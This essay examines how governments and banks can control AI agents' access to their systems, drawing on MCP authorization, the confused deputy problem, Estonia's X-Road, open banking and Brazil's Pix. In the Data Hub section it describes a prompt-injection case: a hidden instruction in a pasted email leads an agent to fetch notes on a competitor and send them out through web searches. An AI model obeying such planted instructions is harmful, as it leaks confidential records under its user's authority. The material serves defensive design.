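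Giving an agent its user's rights also has a weakness, because the agent can read much faster than the user. Ruth may be entitled to open thousands of notes but read only a few in a day, while her agent could read them all in an afternoon. A department that wants to prevent this needs an extra limit for agents, such as a cap on how many companies one person's agent can look up in an hour. The MCP server is a natural place to put it.

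A server can also make errors after a correct check. It may save Ruth's search and give her client a reference to it for later calls. If Owen obtained the reference, a server that relied on it alone would show him her results. MCP's guidance therefore forbids servers to accept such a reference as proof of identity, and recommends tying each one to the user who created it. The July 2026 revision also requires servers to mark the lists and documents they return as "public" or "private", which controls whether shared software between client and server may keep a copy for other callers.

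### The confused deputy

If Owen gets the restricted note through the powerful account, a program with wide rights has used those rights for someone who lacks them, without anyone stealing a password or breaking into Data Hub. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. The company gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep statistics on its own use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, destroying the billing information.

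Hardy wrote that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's rights and its own, and had no way to indicate which it meant to use for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. The engineers added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but some of their applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred what he called a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

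If the Data Hub server used a powerful account, it would be in the same position as the compiler. Owen would supply a company's name, and the server would read the company's record on its own authority. Using a second token in Owen's name is close to Hardy's remedy, because the server then requests the record on Owen's authority alone.

MCP's token rules deal with several versions of this problem:

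- A server must accept only tokens issued for it, so a token that Ruth gave to a calendar service cannot open Data Hub. This works only if the authorization server can tie a token to one server.
- A server must not forward the user's token to the system behind it. That system might wrongly assume that the server had checked the token, and its log could attribute the request to the wrong party.
- A server that passes requests on to an outside service under one fixed identity must get the user's consent for each client that registers with it. Without this, the outside service may remember that Ruth approved the server once and skip its consent screen the next time. An attacker could register a malicious client, send Ruth a link and collect a credential in her name when she clicks it.

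If a government gateway registered once with a national login service and let clients register themselves, it could be open to the attack described in the last rule.

These rules govern tokens, so they don't stop a department from giving its server a database account with unrestricted access and forgetting the record check. Such a server could follow every token rule and still show Owen the note about the factory.

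They also don't help when the model itself is the deputy. Defra's *GitHub Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* applies the term to prompt injection, because the agent follows the attacker's text with the rights of the person it serves. Data Hub is exposed to this because its notes can draw on correspondence with outsiders. If an official pasted a company's email into a note and the email contained a hidden instruction, Ruth's agent might follow it and fetch notes on a competitor. Her token would be valid and she would be entitled to see every note.

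The attacker would also need a way for the agent to send the notes out. Defra warns about agents that can use both a confidential source and a web browser. The Office for Investment wanted DBT Assist to combine Data Hub records with external sources, so the department has to monitor what the assistant sends in external searches as well as what it reads.

### Maryland's rules for its staff

Maryland has published more detailed rules than DBT, but they cover staff use of MCP in general rather than one server. *MCP Server Security* (Bhatt, 2026), written for the state's Department of Information Technology, sets out the rules in a version dated 8 September 2026.

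The Office of Security Management must review and approve an MCP server before any state system may connect to it. Staff may connect only to servers in the office's registry. They may not connect from a personal device, even to an approved server, without a written exception.

The office also assigns each server to one of three tiers, which determine how callers must authenticate:

| Tier | Servers covered | Authentication |
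|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run only on the user's machine and make no calls to remote data sources | None |
| 2 | Remote, with only read-only tools | OAuth (the token system described above) preferred; a personal key allowed under conditions if the vendor doesn't support it |
| 3 | Any tool that can change, send, approve or export something, or any confidential or restricted data | OAuth required, without exception |

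If the office cannot confirm that a server's tools are read-only, the server goes into the top tier. DBT's server would probably belong there even if its tools are read-only, because it handles confidential data.

The ban on fixed keys in the top tier is based on the confused deputy problem. Bhatt argues that when a tool can change things, no one can distinguish an attacker using a compromised key from a legitimate user. A stolen OAuth token poses the same problem, but it expires and usually grants less access. The ban rules out many existing servers. In a study of 5,200 open-source servers that Bhatt cites, 53% relied on fixed keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. However, the tiers cover how callers authenticate to the server, so a server that meets the requirements can still act through an account with broad permissions. Maryland relies on a more general requirement to limit servers to the permissions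 they need.

Remote servers must send an entry for every tool call to a central log that resists tampering. Each entry must include at least the time, the tool and the outcome, but need not identify the user or the record they looked up. A log with only the required fields would show that someone had successfully used a search tool at 10:42, but not that Owen had looked up Company X. The US National Security Agency's guidance recommends recording identities and exact inputs.

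State employees are accountable. Staff must use only approved servers, and managers must report unapproved ones. The security office must audit servers and reassess any whose abilities change. Anyone who suspects that a server has misbehaved must disconnect it, leave the evidence alone and contact the state's security centre within an hour.

The rules explicitly exclude members of the public who use their own AI tools or browser agents on the state's public websites and services. A Maryland resident whose agent fills in a form there doesn't have to follow an approved list or report what the agent did. This limit is sensible for a staff policy, since the state can discipline employees, but not residents, for using the wrong app. However, it leaves out the agents over which the state has least control.

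### What an employer can see and stop

DBT employs or authorises the user, runs the server and chooses the client. It can therefore withdraw Owen's login, train him to check his results, and decide which other tools the assistant has and when the assistant must ask for approval. When the benefits claimant updates her address through an assistant app, her agency runs only the server.

The department designed its client, DBT Assist, to handle material marked Official Sensitive, a label for government information that needs extra care. Users choose from tools built for particular tasks, such as checking a submission to a minister, instead of starting with a blank chat (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). This narrows what people are likely to ask, but the server still has to check every call.

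Choosing the client also lets the department see the conversation. DBT Assist grew out of a tool called Redbox. The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT: Redbox*, an official record from October 2025, states that the department stored a copy of every interaction in a secure repository. If it still does, an investigator can compare what Ruth typed with what the server returned to find out whether she asked for a note or the model fetched it on its own. The benefits agency cannot do this. Staff lose some privacy, and the record acknowledges that the type, tone and content of a person's interactions might identify them.

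The model still belongs to a vendor. Redbox used Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained and the department accessed through Amazon's cloud. The department may have switched models since, and it could do so again without rewriting the server's permissions. Owen still could not read the restricted note, provided the server checks records properly. But the permissions would not stop a worse model from misreporting the two notes he is allowed to read. According to the Redbox record, each user is responsible for checking the answer against its sources.

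A service for the public could not use much of this. A benefits agency that put its server in a private network would shut out its claimants, and it has no right to store their conversations with an app they chose themselves.

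## Estonia's X-Road and what its logs record

Data Hub belongs to one department, which decides who may log in, but governments also need separate organisations to read one another's records. Estonian public bodies and companies have queried each other's databases since 2001 through an exchange called X-Road. The country's Information System Authority (RIA) runs the national system, which Estonians call X-tee. X-Road's logs are much stronger evidence than an ordinary server's, but they omit much of what an investigator would want to know about an agent.

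### How a query travels

Suppose Kadri, an official at an Estonian benefits agency, needs Jaan's current address from the population register. Her agency and the register's owner must both be members of X-Road. According to X-Road's security documentation, a trusted certification authority issues certificates to each organisation when it joins. Each certificate links a cryptographic key to a named organisation. A central server holds the list of members.

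Members connect through security servers, which are gateways between their own systems and the internet. Kadri's software passes her query to her agency's security server, which signs it with the agency's key, encrypts it and sends it to the register's security server. The two servers first prove their identities to each other. As X-Road's *Member Communication Use Case Model* explains, they also check that the other party is a registered member, using settings they periodically download from the central server.

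Even as a member, the agency needs the register owner's permission for each service it uses. The owner might let it look up an address but not a list of someone's children. If Kadri's software sends a request for the list, the register's security server rejects it.

Jaan's address then goes straight back to the agency. The central server holds identities and settings, but X-Road members exchange all data directly with each other and keep the evidence of each exchange themselves. Nobody can steal the country's records by breaking into the central server, because the records are not stored there.

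This also limits what RIA can refuse. It can remove a member from the list, and the other security servers will reject that member's messages once they have downloaded the change. But it cannot block a single suspicious query about Jaan, as the owner of a central gateway could, because the query does not pass through RIA's systems.

### What a log entry proves

A digital signature is a code computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. A separate time-stamping service certifies that the signature existed at a given time. The security server stores the message, signature and time-stamp together, so that a member can prove to an outsider that it received a message (X-Road's *Security Server Architecture*). The original idea was to keep tamper-proof evidence of every message, according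 to *X-Road Logs Explained* by the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), which develops the software.

The register's owner can therefore prove that the benefits agency asked for Jaan's address at 14:07 on 3 March, but can't change the name in the request without breaking the signature. Each side keeps its own log, so if one deletes an entry, the other still has its copy.

The recorded times are slightly inexact because security servers, by default, get time-stamps in batches once a minute. If the time-stamping service fails, they continue to process messages for up to four hours, according to NIIS's *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road*. Members may also be able to log less. NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7* describes a setting that stores only the message headers and another that stores nothing. A headers-only log avoids keeping a second copy of everyone's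 address, but nobody can verify it afterwards or use it as evidence.

Even a full log shows little about Kadri's reasons. Her agency signs the request, not Kadri herself. The message format has header fields for the official's identity and the case that prompted the query, but the agency fills these in and X-Road does not check whether they are true. The register receives the same signed request whether Jaan has applied for housing benefit and Kadri needs his address, or he is her former husband who has applied for nothing and she is abusing her access.

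To tell which it was, an investigator would need the agency's own records of who was logged in and which case she had open. NIIS notes that organisations do not usually sign or time-stamp the logs in their own information systems. The records most likely to expose Kadri are therefore easier to alter than those that show only which agency sent the request.

### Letting residents see who looked

Jaan is well placed to notice an improper query, because he knows whether he applied for a benefit. Estonia's Data Tracker lets residents see who has used their data by logging in to the state portal, eesti.ee. RIA's *Data tracker* explains that RIA supplies a common protocol, but each database owner must build its own service to report the use of its data.

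Joining is voluntary, and only a small share of databases have joined, according to Sepp, Aas and colleagues (2026) in *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, the official explanation of a bill to amend the Public Information Act. If Jaan finds no entries, the database Kadri used may simply not be connected. Entries may also omit the exact fields queried, whether a person or a system made the query, or the reason for it, according to *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a University of Tartu outline for student research.

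The tracker has nonetheless exposed improper access on a large scale, much of it through automated queries rather than individual officials looking people up. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reported that many institutions' information systems were making broader queries than the law allowed. Residents who had not had an appointment for some time could find that doctors had accessed their data. A person who passed on data in a similar way would face a €1,200 fine, and a company or institution a €32,000 fine. Hundreds of companies and institutions, and thousands of accounts in state systems, had this kind of access.

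Those systems had permission to query the databases but requested more than they needed. An agent could easily do the same if it found one tool that returned an address and another that returned a whole file. The register's owner could prevent this by not offering the agency the broader query. The tracker helps only after the register has released the data, and only if a resident checks it.

The bill would make the tracker compulsory for all databases connected to X-Road except those that contain no Estonian personal codes and those that exist only to carry out international agreements. The organisation that made a query would normally have to supply the log entry, because it knows the query's purpose. When the data goes to a private company, the public database that released it would supply the entry instead. The tracker would process the names and personal codes of both the resident and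 the person who made the query.

Some entries would appear late. The police, for example, could withhold a query while the law allowed them to keep an investigation secret, but would have to show it once that restriction ended. The organisation restricting the resident's rights, not RIA, would decide whether to withhold an entry. Entries would normally stay available for three years after they appeared, a period Sepp and colleagues chose to match the time limit for claiming damages from the state.

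Jaan would then see a stated purpose, but the agency itself would have supplied it. If Kadri had selected "housing benefit claim" from a menu, the tracker would show that. Jaan could challenge it if he had never made a claim, but if he had one open, he could not tell whether she had looked at his address for work or out of curiosity.

Very long histories would also be hard to check. Statistics Estonia objected to adopting the tracker in its present form because the agency's mass analysis of data with the names removed could produce thousands of entries. Agents could cause a similar problem, since a busy agent might make thousands of queries while checking and rechecking a claim, too many for a resident to look through. The tracker would need to group queries by task while still letting the resident open each one.

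### The theft of 286,438 photographs

In July 2021 an attacker downloaded the document photographs of 286,438 people from Estonia's identity documents database. The attacker requested the photographs one at a time through a service that RIA ran to let people download their own. RIA explained in a press release on 28 July 2021 that the attacker never gained access to the database itself.

Each request needed a name and a personal identification code, both available from public sources such as the commercial register. The attacker used them to forge a digital certificate in the person's name. RIA had designed the service to require checks by five subsystems, but one of its applications did not check the request properly and treated the attacker as the person in the photograph. The flaw had existed for several years. RIA's *Olukord Eesti küberruumis* (2021), a monthly report on cybersecurity,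 describes the result as an imitation of an authentic query.

The total number of requests revealed the attack, but a simple limit on requests from each internet address might not have helped. The requests came from about 9,000 addresses, according to ERR News' *Hacker downloads close to 300,000 personal ID photos*, which averages about 32 photographs per address. A limit on how often each person could download a photograph would have helped even less, because the attacker posed as a different person each time.

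SK ID Solutions, a company that issues Estonian digital certificates, told RIA on 16 July that it had seen more queries than usual. RIA found the mass download through additional monitoring on 21 July and closed the service. The police arrested a suspect two days later, and RIA reopened the corrected service the same day. In a follow-up statement, RIA (2021) apologised for the flaw and for failing to detect it earlier.

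RIA owned the service, so it could shut down and repair the service without persuading anyone else. But RIA was also responsible for the flaw, and it took five days to act on the first warning. Because Estonia keeps data in separate databases, the attacker got no other document data. The police found the photographs on the suspect's computer and saw no sign that anyone had passed them on.

A signed log would not have revealed the theft, because the service treated each request as coming from the person pictured, and the log would have shown 286,438 people asking for their own photographs. The same could happen with agents if many of them had valid credentials but were following an attacker's instructions. An owner needs to monitor the total number of calls to each tool, compare it with normal use, and have someone on duty who can shut the tool down that day.

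### Estonia's plans for agents

Estonia's government wants to give AI agents their own identities. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal for "AI ID codes" from an advisory board he had set up. An agent acting for a person or company would get limited powers. It might be able to view data but not change it, prepare a document, or prepare a payment up to a set amount, according to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026). The user could get help with one task without handing over all of her rights.

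*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), by the Estonian government's former chief information officer, argues that Estonia aims to extend its existing system for acting on another person's behalf, not to make agents legal persons. It rejects headlines that said Estonia would give AI legal rights. On 12 November, the cabinet approved a bill that would let people register a unique code linking them to software that acts for them (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). Like the tracker bill, it would amend the Public Information Act.

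RIA is also working on how a public service should check an agent's authority. Its project, described in RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, runs from May 2026 to April 2028 with a budget of €1 million. It is partly meant to reduce the risk that public services will depend on foreign companies' proprietary systems. RIA plans to build on X-Road, on the national electronic identity, and on Pääsuke, a service that manages and checks who may represent whom.

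The project treats reading information, taking an action and obtaining a person's approval or signature separately. Permission to read Jaan's claim should not automatically let his agent change it, and permission to prepare a change should not count as his signature. RIA also wants users to be able to withdraw an agent's authority and stop any further action under it. It will test these ideas on one complete service process and has left the detailed design open pending more analysis. Estonia therefore has useful requirements, but not yet a working public system that shows agents can meet them.

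### What an agent's log would need

A public service should be able to establish who is acting, for whom and under what authority, and who is accountable, according to Civil Service World's *Why agent-compatible digital public infrastructure is the next investment governments cannot defer*. An ordinary X-Road signature identifies only the organisation that sent the message. If an AI company joined X-Road and sent requests on behalf of a million customers, every message would have that company's signature.

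The log would need several more fields, and the tool owner could verify some of them much better than others:

| Field | Can the owner verify it without the vendor? | What the check would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Person represented | Yes, through the national identity and representation services | Whose authority the agent is using |
| Permission | Yes, from the access token or the state's record of delegation | Which actions the person has allowed, and until when |
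| Agent | Partly, if each registered code comes with its own key | That the caller has the agent's key, but not what software is using it |
| Model | No | Nothing beyond the vendor's statement |
| Instruction | No | Nothing, unless the person confirms the action separately |

The first two checks are only as reliable as the services behind them. RIA's photograph service also had a field for the requester's identity, and the attacker entered other people's identities in it.

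An agent code would help an owner tell Jaan's own actions from his agent's, and block the agent without locking him out. But Jaan could give the agent's key to another program, or the vendor could replace the software behind it, and in either case the log would still show the same code.

For the model field, the owner could require the vendor to sign a statement with every call, naming the model and version. The signature would prove that the vendor made the statement but not that it was true, just as Kadri's agency can sign a request that gives a false purpose. An auditor would need access to the vendor's systems to check it. The statement would still be useful, because a vendor caught using a different model could not blame a mistake in the agency's log.

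The instruction is harder to record because it may be spread over a long private conversation. The vendor could send a cryptographic hash of the conversation with each call. The agency couldn't read the conversation from the hash, but if the vendor handed over the transcript in a dispute, the agency could check that nobody had edited it since the call. It couldn't check that the transcript was complete and genuine when the vendor hashed it, and the vendor might have deleted the transcript before the dispute.

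For an important change, the agency could instead have Jaan sign the new address with his electronic identity, outside the client. The log would then contain his approval of that exact change, even if the agent had misunderstood his earlier instructions. He would still have to read what he was signing, and he would soon stop reading if the agency asked him to sign every lookup.

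## Open banking: interfaces the state required but did not own

Estonia's government runs the national exchange that connects its databases. Few governments would take over the banks for the same purpose, but people will want agents to read their accounts and pay their bills. Open banking is the main precedent for controlling access to such systems without owning them. It lets customers give an outside company access to their bank accounts through an API. UK and EU law requires banks to provide this access, and limits which companies may use it and the reasons banks may have for refusing them.

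### Apps that had the customer's password

Suppose Amina wants a budgeting app to sort her spending. Before open banking, she would have typed her bank username and password into the app, which then logged in to the bank's website as her and copied the figures from the pages, a practice called screen scraping. It often worked, but it gave the app the same access she had, so she could not let it see her balance without also letting it try to move her money. The only sure way to cut the app off was to change her password, which also cut off any other app that used it. The bank could not easily tell whether a login came from Amina, the app or a thief.

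An API with tokens removes the need to share a password, as JPMorgan Chase pointed out when it announced such an arrangement with Yodlee, a data aggregator that connects many apps to many banks. No law required this contract. European governments chose not to wait for banks to sign such contracts, partly because they wanted more competition, and banks had little reason to help their competitors.

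### The UK order and the EU directive

After investigating retail banking, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued an order in 2017 to the nine largest current account providers in Great Britain and Northern Ireland. According to the CMA's *Roadmap Completion Decision*, the providers had to create and fund an Open Banking Implementation Entity, which would agree common standards and make them available free of charge. Pinsent Masons' *CMA order puts onus on industry* reported at the time that the providers had until 13 January 2018 to develop one standard for reading data and another for both reading and changing it.

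The new body was private and the banks funded it, but the CMA determined its governance, composition and budget, according to the OBIE. A trustee was responsible for getting the work done. The body is now called Open Banking Limited, and the industry is designing a successor, provisionally the "Future Entity", to take over as the main standard setter.

The order did not specify who could call the APIs. Addleshaw Goddard's *Open APIs/Data Access Requirements Framework*, an early summary of the order's requirements, noted that callers were undefined and did not need authorisation, though the implementation body might recommend a "whitelist". The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which took effect on the same day in January 2018, gave customers a right to use outside companies to read their payment accounts or start payments, and required those companies to have a licence. A bank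 could not require a contract first, so it could not make access depend on a fee. Detailed technical standards followed on 14 September 2019, and the UK kept much the same rules after it left the EU.

### From licence to revocation

Amina's budgeting app now has to pass a series of controls before it can read her account.

The company behind the app first applies to a financial regulator, which in the UK is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The company must explain its business and security, and hold insurance against the harm it might cause. The requirements are lighter for a company that only reads accounts than for one that starts payments.

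It then enters a directory, the banks' registry of approved callers. Open Banking Limited runs the UK directory and counted 326 regulated providers in August 2026. Of these, 88 held customers' accounts and 238 were third parties. Only 140 had a product that customers were using.

The company also obtains digital certificates, as X-Road's members do. Under the EU standards, a certificate includes the company's name, its licence number, its regulator and the roles it may perform. The company presents one whenever it connects, so the bank knows which licensed firm is calling. Banks could not reliably identify the firms that used scrapers.

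When Amina links her account, the budgeting app sends her to her bank's own website or app to log in. The bank then gives the budgeting app a token, much as the authorization server did for the benefits claimant. European law limits how much the bank may interfere at this point. Amina gives her consent to the budgeting app, and the bank's job is to confirm her identity. A bank that added pages of warnings, or asked her to register the budgeting app separately, could be creating an unlawful obstacle.

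The token's scope can be narrow. UK apps, for example, can request balances without the details of each transaction. Payments can be limited too. Open Banking Limited explains that with a variable recurring payment, the customer agrees in advance how much a company may take in a given period and when the permission ends. If Amina sets a limit of £200 a month, the bank can refuse a payment that would exceed it, whatever error in the app caused the request.

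Access also expires unless Amina renews it, and she can withdraw it sooner. The EU first required customers to log in at their bank again every 90 days, then extended this to 180. The UK dropped the repeated bank login in 2022 because many customers were losing their connections, and instead had them confirm their consent in the app every 90 days.

| Control | Who can refuse | What a refusal stops |
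|---|---|---|
| Licence | The regulator | All the firm's business of this kind |
| Directory | The directory's operator | The firm's connections to banks that rely on the directory |
| Certificate | The issuer, by revoking it, or the bank, by rejecting it | Every call the firm makes with that certificate |
| Login at the bank | Amina, or the bank if she fails its checks | The app's access to her account |
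| Scope | The bank's server | A call outside the permission, such as a payment above the limit |
| Expiry and revocation | Amina, or the bank once access lapses | All later calls for her account |

The regulator has the broadest power, since it can put a firm out of business, but it sees none of the calls and so cannot stop a single suspicious payment. The bank can, but PSD2 lets it deny a licensed firm access only for objective reasons, backed by evidence, that relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access. The bank must also report the refusal to the regulator. These rules make the tool owner account for refusals that it might otherwise use against competitors.

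### Use, failures and cost in the UK

Use of open banking grew slowly and then became routine. The CMA counted over six million users in June 2022. Open Banking Limited reported 13.3 million in March 2025, or one in five consumers and businesses, up from one in 17 four years earlier. Its June 2026 figure of 18.81 million counts "user connections" instead, so a person who uses the service at two bank brands counts twice.

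Those connections produced 2.81 billion calls that month, about 150 each, or five a day. By September, successful calls had reached 2.92 billion, according to Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats*, and 0.48% of all calls, around 14 million, failed. The failure rate has fallen as use has grown. In October 2025, 2.08 billion calls succeeded and 0.61% failed, as Payment Expert (2025) reported.

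Average availability in September was 99.51% or 99.79%, depending on the method. The lower figure uses each bank's worst-performing function each day, however few people were using it, while the higher one gives more weight to busy functions. The difference can be large for a single bank. At Coutts, the function that lists a customer's accounts was available 96.67% of the time, equivalent to a full day of downtime in the month. The traffic-weighted figure was 99.90%, so most of the downtime must have come when few apps were calling.

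Costs are harder to establish. The nine banks pay for the central body as well as their own interfaces, and the monthly statistics do not include their spending. In the United States, the consumer finance regulator acknowledged that its open banking rule would cost banks up to $47 million a year, according to American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule*.

Scraping continued after the APIs arrived. Apps could lawfully keep logging in as the customer, without identifying themselves, until the EU's technical standards took effect in September 2019. The FCA gave UK firms another six months. Even then, the standards banned only anonymous access, and a bank could choose to let licensed firms use its customer website if they identified themselves. The rules also covered only payment accounts, so an app that showed Amina's pension or mortgage beside her current account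 might still ask for a password.

### Why a bank might build a bad interface

The order made each large bank build and pay for an interface that could help other companies take its customers. If the interface was slow or kept failing, Amina would probably blame the budgeting app.

In April 2019 the CMA issued formal directions to five of the nine banks over delays, particularly in their mobile apps (OBIE, *CMA Issues Directions to 5 Banks*, 2019). The apps mattered because customers who could approve access with a fingerprint in their bank's app were more likely to finish than those who were sent to a web page and had to find an old password. By January 2023, six of the nine banks had met every requirement, according to the CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*. That June the CMA was still writing to Bank of Ireland about its delay in offering variable recurring payments. The CMA confirmed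 that the programme was complete in September 2024, more than six years after the first deadline.

The delays are consistent with banks stalling on purpose, but old computer systems could also have caused them. Finextra's *How did UK open banking APIs perform from 2023 to 2024* found that newer digital banks such as Monzo were fast and almost always available, while some traditional banks took up to 4.5 seconds to answer a call. One transaction can need as many as ten calls, so a customer might wait 45 seconds. Monzo also had competitors it might have wanted to hinder, but it had no decades-old software to connect.

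Regulators could set rules for how well the interfaces performed without settling the banks' motives. Under the EU's technical standards, the interface for outside firms must be as available and as fast as the bank's own online service, and the bank must publish figures for both. Turkish Bank UK, a small bank, posts its figures every quarter because the FCA requires it. On 10 February 2026, its online banking was available 99.51% of the time and its interface for outside firms 100%, according to the bank's *Q1 2026 Stats on Availability and Performance* (2026).

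This comparison is a clever test, since a bank has to keep its own website working to keep its customers, but it is less useful if the website is also poor. The UK therefore has fixed benchmarks as well. Santander's *Our performance and availability* compares the bank with targets of 99.5% availability and no more than 0.5% errors, and Cater Allen's *Our performance* uses a target response time of 750 milliseconds. Santander beat both of its targets from April to June 2026. In September, Santander, Coutts and Bank of Ireland UK all fell below 99.5% for account information on the stricter of the two availability measures. The banks supply these figures and do much of the measuring themselves, although they have a reason to flatter the results.

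The EU's toughest response was to require fallback access, meaning that a bank must let licensed firms in through the pages its customers use if its interface fails to answer five requests in a row within 30 seconds each. A regulator can exempt a bank from building this fallback if it finds that the interface performs well, outside firms have tested and widely used it, and the bank fixes problems promptly. Banks generally dislike having outside software on their customer pages, so the exemption rewards them for building a good interface.

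Fallback access also weakens the other controls. Once the app is inside Amina's online banking, it can see everything the pages show, and the token's narrow scope no longer protects her. The firm must still identify itself, take only what its service needs and keep a log that the regulator can demand. But until the API works again, the regulator has to catch abuse afterwards instead of relying on the bank's server to refuse the call. A government that used the same method to keep its agent servers reliable would face this trade-off every time one failed.

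### The United States and section 1033

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, gives American consumers a right to electronic data about their accounts, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau did not finish the main rule until October 2024.

That rule contained many of the European controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) explains that an outside company could use the data only for the product the customer had requested, and that banks could not charge for access. Banking Dive reported that permission would lapse after a year unless the customer renewed it, and that a customer who withdrew it could make the company delete the data it had collected. The largest institutions were to comply by 1 April 2026 and the smallest by 2030, but banks with less than $850 million in assets were exempt.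 JPMorgan's spokesperson called the rule "open season for more fraud and scams".

Bank trade groups sued on the day the CFPB finalised the rule. After the change of administration, the bureau stopped defending the rule and asked the court to strike it down. In July 2025 JPMorgan told aggregators that it would begin charging for access, with fees that would total hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025). Technology companies complained to the White House, and the CFPB changed course again, asking the court to pause the case so that it could write a new rule.

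JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, argued that "third parties should pay for accessing the banking system". The payments company Stripe called the prices "extortionate", Banking Dive reported. Banks do have real costs to recover from handling requests. JPMorgan counted 1.89 billion outside requests in June 2025 and attributed only 13% to something a customer had just done, according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). The rest reportedly helped app developers prevent fraud or improve their products. The count comes from a bank arguing for fees, and fraud prevention helps customers even when they didn't prompt the request. But free access gives callers little reason to limit their requests.

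The aggregators gave in, and by November 2025 JPMorgan had signed paid contracts with the companies behind more than 95% of the data requests on its systems, according to The MortgagePoint's *JPMorgan Chase, Fintechs Agree on Data Payments* (2025). A JPMorgan spokesman said, "The free market worked." The contracts show that token-based access can spread without a mandate. They are weaker evidence that the price was fair, because an aggregator that lost access to the country's largest bank would have had trouble keeping its own customers.

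The federal rule has not been repealed, but it has no force. A court in Kentucky suspended its deadlines on 29 October 2025 and barred the CFPB from enforcing it during the rewrite, and an appeals court paused the appeals in March 2026. The bureau sent a new proposal to the White House for review on 6 August. It was still under review in October, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from Bloom Credit, which sells data software to banks. Nobody outside government had seen the text. The CFPB was reportedly considering a compromise that would let banks charge after a certain number of free requests (PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*). Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reported that experts expected either the banks or the technology companies to sue, depending on the fees. Two bills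 in New York would ban fees there and extend the right to small businesses, but both were still in committee.

Fees have had most of the attention, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) says they are a small part of the rule and that most of the duties on banks and outside companies will probably survive in some form. Scraping continues. In November 2025 Wells Fargo and PNC told the aggregator Trustly to stop scraping their customers' accounts, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*. The banks had to make these demands themselves, whereas a European regulator could have taken up the dispute under a settled rule about how Trustly must identify itself.

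### What carries over to agents

The most useful part of open banking to copy is how it identifies callers. A bank can check a caller's certificate against a licence, whereas an MCP client gives its own name without verification. A benefits agency could accept calls only from vendors with such a certificate, and could tie each token to the vendor's secret key so that someone who stole only the token could not use it. The vendor would also have a licence that could be revoked and insurance to pay for damage. A regulator can manageably supervise a few hundred firms, and far fewer companies supply the leading AI apps.

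Revocation also carries over well to agents, because it works at several levels. Amina can cut off one app, her bank can block a firm that it has good evidence is committing fraud, and the regulator can remove the firm from the market. None of them needs the app's cooperation. A limit such as £200 a month is just as reliable, because the bank applies it without knowing why the software asked for the money. The limit would hold even if the software were a model that had misread an email, or if Amina moved to another vendor. Brazil's central bank applies limits to payments in Pix, a system it runs itself.

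Conformance tests carry over only partly from open banking to AI agents. In open banking, they mostly test the bank's side by sending a set request and checking whether the reply has the form the standard requires. An agency could test an MCP server the same way, and a regulator could require private owners to have theirs tested. Testing the caller is much harder. A budgeting app is ordinary software written for a stated purpose, so a regulator who knows that purpose can predict most of its calls. An agent chooses its calls as it goes. Even if its vendor is properly certified, it could pass a thousand trial tasks and then follow an instruction hidden in the next document it reads.

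A firm's licence is also no evidence of how its next model will behave. Regulators could require notice of each change of model, or new tests, but vendors update models often and the tests would have the weakness just described. People can also run a capable open model on their own computers, where there may be no firm to license. A bank that insists on a certificate can refuse such an agent at its API, but the agent's owner might then give it a password and have it log in through the bank's website, which is how the budgeting apps began.

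Agents also make consent less specific. Amina knew roughly what a budgeting app would do with her transactions, and the firm had to keep to that service. If she asks an agent to "sort out my finances", the purpose is so broad that almost any call could fit it. The EU standards would help by limiting an app to reading an account four times a day when the customer isn't actively asking for the information, unless the bank agrees to more. But the bank would have to decide whether a call an agent makes at three in the morning, working on a request from the previous afternoon, counts as the customer asking.

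## Brazil's Pix: limits and refusals in a state-run payment system

Brazil's central bank owns Pix, the country's instant payment system, and writes its rules. Private banks and payment companies offer Pix in their apps, but payments between them pass through a settlement system the central bank operates. The central bank can therefore block a payment itself, whereas Estonia's RIA cannot block individual queries and the UK's regulators cannot block individual calls to a bank.

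Pix opened in November 2020. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025), the central bank's own review, Pix carried 79.8 billion payments worth R$35.3 trillion in 2025, 26% more payments than in 2024. About 148 million individuals used it in December 2025, or 86% of Brazilians over 14. The median payment is R$36 (about $6.50).

### Where a payment can stop

Suppose Beatriz owes a plumber R$600. He has registered his phone number as a Pix key, which stands in for his account details. She types the number into her bank's app, and her bank looks it up in a directory that the central bank runs. The app shows her the plumber's name, and she confirms with a fingerprint or password. Her bank sends a signed order to the settlement system, which moves R$600 from her bank to his, and his bank credits his account. This takes seconds, but the payment can stop at several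 points.

| Stage | Who can stop the payment | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the payment | Beatriz's bank | From a phone she has not registered, she can send at most R$200 at a time and R$1,000 a day |
| Looking up the key | Central bank | The directory withholds the account details if the plumber's bank has marked him as a fraudster |
| Checking her limit | Beatriz's bank | The bank sets a limit based on her risk and habits, and she can set it to zero |
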